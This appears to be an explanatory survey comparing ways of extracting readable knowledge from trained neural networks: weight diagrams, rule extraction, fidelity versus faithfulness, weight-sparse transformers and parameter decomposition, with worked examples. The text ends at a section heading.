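# Comparing methods for extracting knowledge from neural networks: weights, hidden activations, clusters and outputs

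## What can be inspected in a trained network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers, the weights, until the outputs for a set of examples are close to the desired ones. A trained network may classify heart patients as sick or healthy, or turn English spelling into sounds, but it contains only numbers, not statements about hearts or spelling. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to derive readable descriptions from those numbers, which in the 1990s was often called knowledge extraction.

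Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* (1997), gave several reasons for wanting such a description. Some countries forbid lenders to refuse credit without stating a reason, and a network's output alone does not provide one. Engineers of safety-critical systems have to decide whether to trust a network they do not fully understand. A psychologist who builds a network to model human reading learns little from it without understanding how it works.

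The literature is large. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on extracting if-then rules alone. It dates the first method to 1988 and finds that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and recently revived. Besides rule extraction, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) covers the direct study of internal representations, the extraction of automata (machines with a finite set of states), and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much an output changes when an input changes.

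### Weights, hidden activations and outputs

The simplest useful case is a feedforward network with one hidden layer. "Feedforward" means that signals run from input to output and never loop back; the hidden layer is the row of units in between. Write Iₖ for the value of input unit k, Hᵢ for hidden unit i and Oⱼ for output unit j. Then

Hᵢ = f( Σₖ vₖᵢ Iₖ − θᵢ )

Oⱼ = f( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Hᵢ − θⱼ )

The v's and w's are weights. vₖᵢ sets how strongly input k influences hidden unit i, and wᵢⱼ sets how strongly hidden unit i influences output j. Each θ is a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed for the unit's activation to exceed 0.5. (Current texts usually add a "bias" instead, which is the threshold with its sign reversed.) The function f maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1. The usual choice in the 1990s was the logistic function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 0.5 at x = 0. Current networks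 have many hidden layers and often a different f, but they still have weights, activations and outputs.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to run by hand. Suppose hidden unit 1 has weights 2 and −1 from the two inputs, hidden unit 2 has weights −1 and 3, the output unit has weights 3 and −2 from the two hidden units, and every threshold is 1. Switch the first input on and leave the second off:

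- Hidden unit 1: f(2×1 − 1×0 − 1) = f(1) = 0.73
- Hidden unit 2: f(−1×1 + 3×0 − 1) = f(−2) = 0.12
- Output: f(3×0.73 − 2×0.12 − 1) = f(0.95) = 0.72

If anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, the answer is yes. The same sums for all four on/off inputs give this:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.08 | no |
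| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.72 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.28 | no |

The table omits the six weights and three thresholds because they are the same in every row. The two middle columns hold the hidden activations, which are the values of the internal units for a given input. Together they form a vector, which is (0.73, 0.12) for the input just worked through. An outsider sees only the last two columns.

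An analyst can also compare the rows with each other and cluster inputs whose hidden activation vectors lie close together. Here the two inputs in which input 2 is on are the closest pair, and the other two form the second pair. The only input with the answer yes is therefore grouped with one whose answer is no. The grouping reflects real structure in the hidden layer, but it follows input 2, not the answer.

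A simple recurrent network adds a memory. Its hidden layer receives the current input and a copy of its own activations from one step earlier, which makes it suitable for sequences such as sentences. Wermter (2000), in *Knowledge Extraction from Transducer Neural Networks*, writes the two layers at time t as

Hₗ(t) = f( Σₖ wₖₗ Iₖ(t) + Σₘ wₘₗ Hₘ(t−1) )

Oⱼ(t) = f( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Hᵢ(t) )

The printed equations omit the thresholds, though his weight diagrams include them.

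In the tiny network, the extra term could be a weight of −2 to hidden unit 1 from its own previous activation. If the memory starts at zero, the input (1, 0) produces 0.72 as before. When (1, 0) is presented a second time, hidden unit 1 computes f(1 − 2×0.73) = f(−0.46) = 0.39, hidden unit 2 stays at 0.12, and the output is 0.48. The answer has changed from yes to no, although the input and the weights are the same. A complete table of inputs and outputs fully describes the behaviour of a feedforward network, but for a recurrent network the table would need a row for every possible history. This is the main reason methods that work well on feedforward networks can fail on recurrent ones.

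### What it means to extract knowledge

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), defined their task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies cases as the network does. This definition fits much of the field. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, similarly wanted models that mimic the network but are more intelligible. Matching the network and being easy to understand are conflicting goals. A full list of the weights reproduces the network exactly but doesn't help people understand it, while a single short rule is easy to understand but, for most networks, wrong on many inputs.

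Descriptions therefore differ in their level of abstraction, that is, in how far they stand from the individual numbers. The tiny feedforward network allows at least three. At the bottom is the list of nine weights and thresholds. Somewhat higher is a statement about the hidden layer, for instance that hidden unit 2 is active mainly when input 2 is on. At the top is a rule:

IF input 1 is on AND input 2 is off THEN yes

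The rule is correct for all four inputs, and it is the only one of the three descriptions that a person could use without a calculator. But it does not show that the network's "no" is much stronger for (0, 1) than for (0, 0), or that the network has two hidden units.

Wermter calls the weights the lowest level of interpretation. He ranks hidden activations above them, because a single activation already sums up several weighted connections, and state machines higher still. A higher level is not necessarily better, since someone who wants to predict what happens when a particular connection breaks needs the low-level description rather than a higher-level rule.

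### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

An extracted description can be right in three ways. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the description gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Faithfulness is the extent to which it matches both the network's answers and how the network computes them.

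In an invented example, a network has learned to sort ten mushrooms into poisonous and edible. It has inputs for smell and cap colour, but its weights from the colour input are zero, so it uses only smell. An analyst who has seen only the network's answers, not its weights, proposes the rule "IF the cap is red THEN poisonous".

| Mushrooms | Foul smell | Red cap | Truth | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
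| 1–4 | yes | yes | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous |
| 5 | yes | yes | edible | poisonous | poisonous |
| 6 | no | no | poisonous | edible | edible |
| 7–9 | no | no | edible | edible | edible |
| 10 | yes | no | poisonous | poisonous | edible |

The network is right on eight of the ten mushrooms. The rule is right on seven, so its accuracy is 70%, and it matches the network on nine, so its fidelity is 90%. But the rule is not faithful, because it refers to colour, which plays no part in the network's computation. Its fidelity is high because colour and smell happen to go together in nine of these mushrooms. If mushroom 10 had been edible, the rule would have been more accurate than the network, with eight right instead of seven, but its fidelity would still have been 90% and it would still have been wrong about colour.

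An extracted model's accuracy can also differ from its fidelity on real data. Craven and Shavlik measured both for TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree (a branching series of questions) to imitate a network. On heart-disease records, the networks were 84.5% accurate on test cases and the extracted trees 81.8%, while the trees agreed with the networks on 94.1%. On promoters, which are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the trees were 87.6% accurate but agreed with the networks on only 85.7% of cases, so they matched the truth more often than they matched the networks. The networks themselves were 90.6% accurate. Because the question has a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of the two is right whenever a tree and a network disagree, so the trees must have been right and the networks wrong on nearly 6% of the test cases. A doctor or a biologist may welcome those answers,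 but they are errors in the trees' description of the networks, and an accuracy figure alone would not have revealed them.

A single test input, a red cap without the smell, would be enough to expose the mushroom rule. But an account can also be unfaithful in a way that no number of test inputs reveals. Suppose an analyst explains the tiny network as follows: hidden unit 1 registers input 1, hidden unit 2 registers input 2, and the output unit answers yes when only hidden unit 1 is active. This account gives the right answer on every possible input, so its fidelity is 100%. However, hidden unit 1 also responds to input 2. Its activation drops from 0.73 to 0.50 when input 2 comes on, so part of the comparison takes place before the output layer. To catch this kind of mistake, the analyst has to look at the hidden activations, or change something inside the network and check whether the output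 changes as the account predicts.

Writers do not always distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), for example, discusses which explanations are "more faithful" under the heading of fidelity. Older studies mostly measured fidelity and had no settled word for faithfulness, though researchers knew of the problem. Bullinaria warned that an analysis can suggest that a network works in ways it does not, especially when the network has far more hidden units than the task requires.

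### The taxonomy of 1995

Most later surveys start from the classification in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). The paper proposes five criteria for comparing rule-extraction methods: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation required, the method's portability to other kinds of network, and what it calls translucency. Quality includes accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain consistency as whether rules from different training runs make the same predictions. Comprehensibility in practice means counting the rules and the conditions in them.

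Translucency is the criterion that people remember. It concerns how far a method looks inside the network, and it yields three classes.

Decompositional methods find a rule for each hidden and output unit separately, then combine the rules. (*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) credits the term "decompositional" to Craven and Shavlik.) In the tiny network, we can treat each unit as on when its weighted sum exceeds its threshold of 1 and off otherwise. Hidden unit 1, with weights 2 and −1, is on only if input 1 is on and input 2 is off. Hidden unit 2, with weights −1 and 3, is on whenever input 2 is on. The output unit, with weights 3 and −2, is on only if hidden unit 1 is on and hidden unit 2 is off. Substituting the first two rules into the third gives the same rule as earlier, which is yes if input 1 is on and input 2 is off.

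It works here, but it approximates the real activations, 0.73 and 0.12, as 1 and 0. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods generally assume that units settle into discrete values after training. Where many units have activations near 0.5, the combined rules may not match what the network does. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents a decompositional algorithm that avoids this approximation by converting a network exactly into a decision tree. The same paper lists transparency, computational complexity and scalability as difficulties of the decompositional approach on large networks.

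Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs, and fit a rule or a tree to the resulting table. For the tiny network, the analyst needs to test only four input combinations to find the same rule, without looking at the weights. Twenty on/off inputs have more than a million combinations, so in practice these methods have to sample, and the quality of the result depends on the quality of the sample. The methods are also highly portable. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN, which is a pedagogical method, would work just as well on a classifier that is not a neural network.

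Eclectic methods combine the two. Andrews and colleagues defined them as techniques that use knowledge of the architecture or the weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm", as quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*. DEDEC, a method from 1994, fits this definition. According to Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, it uses the input weights to rank the inputs by importance, selects clusters of cases using the important inputs, and passes them to an ordinary rule-learning program.

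El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare translucency to a distinction in current use, between model-specific methods, which depend on the internals of one type of model, and model-agnostic ones, which do not. The division of this subject into weights, hidden activations, clusters and outputs is finer than either, and it maps onto the 1995 classes only roughly:

| What the analyst uses | Nearest class of 1995 | Typical product |
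|---|---|---|
| Weights | decompositional | a role or a rule for each unit |
| Hidden activations | decompositional or eclectic | directions that go with some property of the input |
| Clusters of hidden activations | eclectic, if the clusters then serve to build rules or states | groups of inputs, or the states of a machine |
| Outputs only | pedagogical | rules or a decision tree |

The classes fit the middle rows least well, because Andrews and colleagues were classifying methods that produce rules, and a cluster diagram or a plot of hidden activations is not a rule. Making one requires looking inside the network, so the method is not pedagogical, but it doesn't produce the rules expected of the other two classes.

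The scheme also fits recurrent networks poorly. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues acknowledged in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most techniques up to then had dealt with feedforward networks. When Jacobsson reviewed methods for recurrent networks, he kept the 1995 criteria but had to add others, such as how a method divides the continuous space of hidden activations into separate states. He found only one algorithm that ignored the network's internal state, so purely pedagogical methods for recurrent networks were almost nonexistent, at least until 2006.

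### Two networks that several methods share

Most papers apply one method to one network, so it is hard to tell whether a disappointing result comes from the method or the network. Two older studies are useful because each author ran several methods on a single trained network. Both networks are tiny by current standards.

Wermter trained a simple recurrent network to label each word of a sentence as part of a noun group, verb group or prepositional group. The network receives only the word's class, through seven input units (noun, verb, adverb, adjective, preposition, determiner and pronoun). It has three hidden units, and one output unit for each of the three groups. The data are 15 sentences (76 words) from spoken conversations about scheduling appointments. In "That is the Thursday after Easter", the determiner "the" belongs to a noun group. In "I thought in the next week", it belongs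 to a prepositional group because it follows "in". The input for "the" is identical in both sentences, so the network can label both correctly only by using its memory of earlier words. Wermter had trained larger versions on several thousand words for a working speech system, and made this one smaller so that he could examine it in detail. After 150,000 training steps, each on a single word, it labelled all 76 words correctly.

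Bullinaria's feedforward network converts the letters of English words into phonemes, the units of sound in speech. Its input is a window of 13 letter positions with 26 units each, one per letter of the alphabet. A word moves through the window one letter at a time, and the network produces the sound of the middle letter, using the surrounding letters as context. The output has two sets of 38 phoneme units because a letter can stand for one phoneme, two (the "x" in "box") or none (the "e" in "cake"). Since it is not obvious which sound belongs to which letter, the training procedure considers every possible alignment for a word and trains on the one that currently gives the smallest error.

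Bullinaria trained the network on 2,998 one-syllable words. It learned all of them, including irregular ones, and pronounced 98.8% of a standard set of 166 invented words acceptably. It has 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task needs. He included the extra units because he also wanted to model reading disorders after brain damage, which required a network that loses its abilities gradually when parts of it fail.

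| | Phrase-labelling network | Reading network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | simple recurrent | feedforward |
| Input units | 7 | 338 |
| Hidden units | 3 | 300 |
| Output units | 3 | 76 |
| Weights and thresholds | 45 | 124,576 |
| Training items | 76 words | 12,744 letters in 2,998 words |
| Hidden activations over all items | 228 | about 3.8 million |

The numbers in the last rows come from multiplying the layer sizes, and they matter for every method. All 45 weights and thresholds of the phrase-labelling network fit into one small diagram, but nobody can look through 124,576 of them. The hidden activations of the reading network are points in a 300-dimensional space, which nobody can picture without first discarding most of the dimensions.

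Both networks also make no errors on their own training data, so accuracy and fidelity are the same there. A description that fits all 76 words or all 2,998 could describe the network or just the patterns of English. Telling which it describes requires testing new inputs or looking inside the network.

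## What can be read directly from the weights?

The weights stop changing when training ends, and together with the inputs they determine everything the network does. Someone who understood all the weights would need no other method. The oldest way to try to understand them is to draw them.

### Hinton diagrams

A Hinton diagram is a grid of boxes, one for each weight. A box's column shows the sending unit, and its row shows the receiving unit. White boxes are positive weights, black boxes are negative weights, and larger boxes are stronger weights. Wermter drew three such diagrams of his phrase-labelling network, after 100, 600 and 150,000 training steps.

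After 100 steps the network labelled every word as part of a noun group. The diagram shows that the weights from the word classes to the hidden units were still small and similar, so the hidden layer responded in much the same way to every word. Its weights to the verb-group and prepositional-group outputs were negative, and its weights to the noun-group output were close to zero. Because hidden activations are always above zero, the hidden layer lowered the first two outputs for every word, leaving the noun-group output highest. Noun groups are the most common label in the data, so giving this answer every time was the quickest way to reduce the error.

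After 600 steps the network got all noun and verb groups right. Nouns, pronouns and determiners now had positive weights to the hidden units, which had positive weights to the noun-group output. Verbs inhibited the hidden units, which otherwise inhibited the verb-group output, so a verb allowed that output to rise. The network still got prepositional groups wrong because they depend on earlier words, and the weights from the memory had only begun to change.

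After 150,000 steps the network got every label right, but the diagram was much harder to read than when the network was still making mistakes. The first hidden unit mattered mainly for prepositional groups, the second for verb groups and the third for noun groups, but each label also depended on the other units. Wermter calls this a distributed representation and says it is not easy to interpret directly.

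He gives three reasons for the difficulty. Weights are static, so they do not show how a recurrent network moves from one state to the next. For example, the boxes are the same whichever label "the" receives. The knowledge is also spread over many weights and activations, and larger networks have too many weights to inspect. He mentions two partial remedies, which are removing very small weights and replacing groups of similar weights with their average.

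### A large weight is not always an important one

The size of a box can mislead even when there is only one unit to read. Suppose a unit has weights 5, 4 and 3 from inputs A, B and C, and is on when the weighted sum exceeds its threshold. The rule it follows depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | The unit is on if |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | A or B is on |
| 4.5 | A is on, or B and C are both on |
| 6 | any two of the three are on |
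| 7.5 | A is on, and so is B or C |
| 10 | all three are on |

With a threshold of 6, C counts for as much as A despite its smaller weight. With a threshold of 3.5, C makes no difference. Seeing this requires working through the sums.

Three on/off inputs allow only eight combinations, but 16 allow 65,536. Suppose a voting network with 16 inputs and a single output unit is trained to output yes when more than half of its inputs are on. It has no hidden units to interpret, but unless training makes the weights almost equal, a reader of the diagram would have to work out which combinations push the sum over the threshold.

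### Turning weights into rules

Early programs extracted rules from the weights automatically by searching for every set of inputs sufficient to switch a unit on and writing each set down as a rule. The number of possible sets doubles with every added input, and the output can be as hard to read as the weights. A condition like "at least 9 of these 16" becomes 11,440 separate rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that one such program, limited to four conditions per rule, still produced more than 400 rules for a single output unit.

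Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method looks directly for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". In a slightly simplified version of their example, a unit has a threshold of 10, weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.1 from inputs A, B and C, and weights of 1.2 and 1.0 from inputs D and E.

1. Group similar weights. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two lie within 0.25 of each other. This leaves {6.2, 6.0, 6.1} and {1.2, 1.0}.
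2. Replace each weight with its group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop the groups that cannot matter. D and E together add at most 2.2. With one large input they reach 8.3, which is still too little, and two large inputs reach 12.2 without them. So D and E go.
4. Adjust the threshold, which the paper calls the bias. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds, because averaging and dropping can shift the point at which a unit switches on. In this example the threshold can stay at 10.
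5. Write the rule. The unit is on if 6.1 times the number of active inputs among A, B and C exceeds 10. One input gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule is:

IF at least 2 of {A, B, C} are on THEN the unit is on

If several groups remain, the rule at first contains several weights. The program then replaces it with plain M-of-N rules if five or fewer are enough, and otherwise keeps the weighted version.

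Step 3 can introduce errors. If there were four small inputs of 1.1 instead of two, one large input and all four small ones would add up to 10.5, so the small group could matter. The program then applies a second test, in which it sets the group's contribution to zero on each training example and drops the group if the unit never switches. The rule and the network may then disagree on a combination that did not occur in training. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the errors in extracted rules to the combined effect of small weights like these.

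They tried the method only on networks built from known rules in biology. They gave a large weight to each connection that a rule required and small weights to additional connections, then trained the network on examples and extracted the corrected rules. Starting from rules helps because the hidden units already have names and the weights are already in a few clusters. The method also assumes that units end up close to fully on or fully off and that training does not change what they stand for.

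The two real test problems were finding promoters in DNA and finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. The original biological rules were right on 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice examples. The extracted rules were far more accurate on new examples, where their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the trained networks. For promoters, nine rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections. Among other things, they showed that after training the network no longer used the original rules about the twist of the DNA.

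Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity only on the training examples:

| Agreement with the network | Splice junctions | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| M-of-N, all examples | 93% | 99% |
| Search for sufficient sets, all examples | 86% | 87% |
| M-of-N, examples the network got wrong | 31% | 10% |
| Search for sufficient sets, examples the network got wrong | 38% | 24% |

For anyone who wants to know why a network fails, the third row matters more than the high agreement in the top row. The rules reproduce what the network gets right but rarely reproduce its mistakes. The promoter figures need some caution, since the paper gives 98% agreement where the network was right, which cannot average out to 99% overall. In tests on artificial problems, the extracted rules usually captured the correct concept from fewer training examples than the network needed. Towell and Shavlik think this is because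 extraction removes small weights that reflect chance patterns in the training data. If so, removing those weights improves accuracy but makes the rules a less faithful description of the network.

The method's main limitation, as Towell and Shavlik acknowledge, is that it needs a network that was already readable before training. Wermter's network started from random weights and ended with a distributed code, so the method does not apply to it, or to most networks in use.

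### Giving names to hidden units in vision models

The hidden units in a large network have no names. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares reading a network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which has all its instructions but no variable names. In a network that classifies images, only the first layer has natural labels, because its weights connect to the red, green and blue values of pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. Deeper in the network, an analyst can learn little from a strong weight between two units without knowing what both units respond to. Some units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no single name describes them.

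Voss and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They named units by feature visualization, in which a program generates an image that strongly excites the unit. Once the units at both ends of a connection have been visualized, the weights between them can be interpreted. For instance, one unit that detects cars has weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. The weights show how the named units combine, but the names come from what excites each unit, so the method does not rely on weights alone.

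Factorization can reduce the number of weights by rewriting many of them as mixtures of a few shared patterns. For example, six units that detect a border between fine and coarse texture mainly combined two patterns, one for each kind of texture. However, a pattern may itself mix several meanings, and each group of units gets its own set of patterns, which makes it hard to form a picture of the whole network.

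Voss and colleagues also looked across several layers at once by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results, a method they call expanded weights. This ignores the function f that each unit applies to its sum, so it can give a completely wrong answer. Suppose two hidden units receive the same input x, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. Each passes on its sum if it is positive and otherwise gives 0, and the output adds the two. The expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that x has no effect, but the output is the absolute value of x. They found this kind of cancellation in real units that detect boundaries in either direction.

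Even with good names, analysts usually look only at the largest weights. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the many small weights matter.

### Networks built to have readable weights

One way to deal with the small weights is to train a network in which most weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its MLP layers are ordinary hidden layers that process each token separately. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

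They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary ("dense") models of similar ability.

The clearest case is closing a string, where Python requires the same kind of quotation mark at both ends. One hidden unit is active on either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the current position, where it determines which mark comes next. The whole circuit has nine connections, so a diagram can show all of them.

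A circuit for closing nested lists provided a better test of interpretations read from the weights. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. If this interpretation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which is some evidence that the two kinds of model work alike on this task.

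But the team found the circuits through searches guided by a particular task, not from the weights alone, and took about a day to understand each of the three it studied by hand. The four components of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the team thinks a reader could have found it without knowing the task. They do not expect this for the list circuit, whose main channels have 283. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to build a frontier model this way. They have early results on training a sparse model alongside a dense one to help explain the dense one.

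What about single weights, without choosing a task first? Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short description of those places as a piece of code, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score it, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not:

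recovery = 1 − (error with the weight partly restored − normal error) / (error without the weight − normal error)

In a hypothetical example, the error is normally 2.00, rises to 2.10 without the weight, and falls to 2.01 when the weight is restored only in the described places. The recovery is then 0.9. Restoring the weight everywhere else should barely reduce the error. Otherwise, the description has missed many of the places where the weight matters. A description passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 in the described places and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and if the description covers at most half of the text.

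On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This large difference appeared with each of the four language models used to write the descriptions, although the percentages varied a lot. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some of them may have a role that the descriptions, which rarely refer to more than two or three neighbouring words, could not express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes. For dense models, the result suggests that the single weight is the wrong unit to interpret, which is also the motivation for parameter decomposition.

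Bilinear layers keep the ordinary number of weights and change the arithmetic instead. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the form of such a layer as

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024): g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here W and V are two sets of weights, and ⊙ means that the layer multiplies Wx and Vx entry by entry. The layer applies no nonlinear function f to the sums, so each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the weights determine the coefficient of each product exactly. Suppose one output has weights (1, 1) in W and (1, −1) in V. It computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The output rises with the size of the first input and falls with the size of the second, which neither row of weights shows by itself.

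With many inputs, a standard technique called eigendecomposition does the same job. It rewrites each output as a sum of squares

λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + …

where each u is a pattern of inputs and each λ is the strength and sign of its effect. If a few of the λ's are much larger than the rest, a few patterns describe the output well. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found such structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and report that the layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. The analysis needs no input data, so it cannot depend on a poor choice of examples. However, it is exact for one layer at a time. Two stacked layers already produce products of four inputs, and someone still has to work out what the patterns mean.

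### Language models as readers of weights

In 2026 several groups tried giving a network's weights to a language model. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes language models trained to read the weights of other networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that these models reach up to 99% accuracy on unseen cases when simulating small transformers, and that they use ordinary code for part of the calculation. Simulating a network means predicting its output, which a model can do without producing a description that a person could use.

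Whether general models can read a network's weights without special training is in dispute. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read small networks from their raw weights. Others reproduced part of it and found that the readings depended on the weights being intact, but critics doubt that raw weights help much in predicting the effect of an edit. The paper's own experiments, on networks that make clinical predictions, compare language models given the weights but no tools, the weights and a calculator, or a calculator and only the network's predictions. This is the right comparison because if the third group does as well as the second, access to the weights did not help.

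*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) constructs weights that are meant to be readable, instead of interpreting trained ones. A language model writes the weights of a small network in code, tests the result and revises it, without the usual training procedure. This produced compact, accurate transformers for arithmetic and for classifying text as positive or negative. The weights have a stated purpose from the start, much like those of Towell and Shavlik's networks before training. However, the evidence that they are readable comes from audits by language models, which is weaker than a test with human readers.

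## Can the weights be split into parts with separate jobs?

In an ordinary network, a single weight is usually too small a unit to interpret, and a whole layer is too large. Parameter decomposition looks for units in between by writing each weight matrix (the grid of weights between two layers) as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Ideally, each of these simpler matrices has one job, such as passing on the information that a bracket is open.

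### Rank-one parts

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which means that two lists of numbers are enough to specify it. The read direction v determines how strongly the part responds to an input x, and the write direction u determines what it adds to the layer's output:

output of the part = (v·x) u

Here v·x is one number, the sum of the inputs weighted by v. A layer with two inputs and two outputs might split like this:

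| | Weights to output 1 | Weights to output 2 | Read direction v | Write direction u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | | |
| Part A | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Part B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Part A responds to the sum of the two inputs and part B to their difference. On the input (1, 1), part B contributes nothing, and part A alone produces the layer's output of (4, 4). On the input (1, −1), only part B contributes. None of the four original weights shows this division.

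The same layer can be divided in many other ways. One part could hold the weights to output 1 and another the weights to output 2, but then each of the inputs above would need both parts. Which split is better depends on which inputs occur, so parameter decomposition needs data to find its description of the weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole small language model in this way. They allowed more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, because a network can hold more mechanisms than it has units. They also trained a second network to predict, from the language model's hidden activations, the causal importance of each part at each position in a text. A value of 0 means that removing the part, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the part has to stay.

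### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

An obvious way to check the importances is to remove every unnecessary part at once and see whether the output stays the same. But this check can pass when the importances are wrong. Suppose three parts contribute +3, −3 and +1 to a total, and the network answers yes if the total is positive:

| Removed | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | yes |
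| the +3 and the −3 | 1 | yes |
| only the +3 | −2 | no |
| only the −3 | 4 | yes |
| half of the +3 | −0.5 | no |

Removing the +3 and the −3 together changes nothing, so a check that only removes them together would accept both as unnecessary. But removing the +3 alone flips the sign. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unnecessary parts be removable in any combination and to any degree without changing the network's full output, which here is the total and not just the yes or no. Removing only the −3 also changes the total, from 1 to 4, so both parts count as necessary on this input.

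The weaker check would also accept a decomposition that has nothing to do with the network. An analyst could invent one part for each training example that gives the right output there, and mark it as unnecessary everywhere else. One more part could make the total equal the original weights. Each example would then need only one part and every output would be correct, but the decomposition would be a lookup table of the training data. The stricter rule excludes it because switching on other invented parts ruins the output.

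The rule also lets analysts combine explanations. If one set of parts explains how a model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns, a network containing both sets should still do both tasks. Without that property, analysts could not explain the whole network by combining explanations of single inputs.

### The five loss terms

Nobody can test every combination, because partial removal allows infinitely many. Bushnaq and colleagues sample from them instead. They multiply each part by

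m = g + (1 − g) r

where g is its importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the part stays whole. If g is 0, then m equals r and can take any value from 0 to 1.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, trains the parts and the importances together by minimizing a weighted sum of five penalties:

L = β₁L(adversarial) + β₂L(random) + β₃L(importance) + β₄L(frequency) + β₅L(leftover)

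1. For the adversarial penalty, a search adjusts the r's to make the output as different as possible from the original network's. The penalty is the difference it achieves.
2. The random penalty measures the same difference with r's drawn at random. It keeps the average case accurate and stops training from stalling early on.
3. The importance penalty adds up gᵖ over all parts and positions, so that as few parts as possible count as necessary. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 costs 0.25 at the start and 0.76 at the end, compared with 1 for a full importance, so intermediate values become poor value.
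4. The frequency penalty discourages parts that do several jobs. If s is the sum of a part's gᵖ values over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). A part that is fully important at eight positions costs about 25.4, whereas two parts with four positions each cost 18.6 together. The importance penalty would charge 8 in both cases, so it gives no reason to separate two unrelated jobs.
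5. The leftover penalty is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. The leftover has an importance of 0 by definition, so the output also has to survive its removal.

The first two terms measure differences using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions become more different.

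The first and fourth terms are the main additions to an earlier method, which removed parts only at random. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversarial term, a search could identify combinations of parts whose removal did much more damage than random removal.

### Results on a small language model

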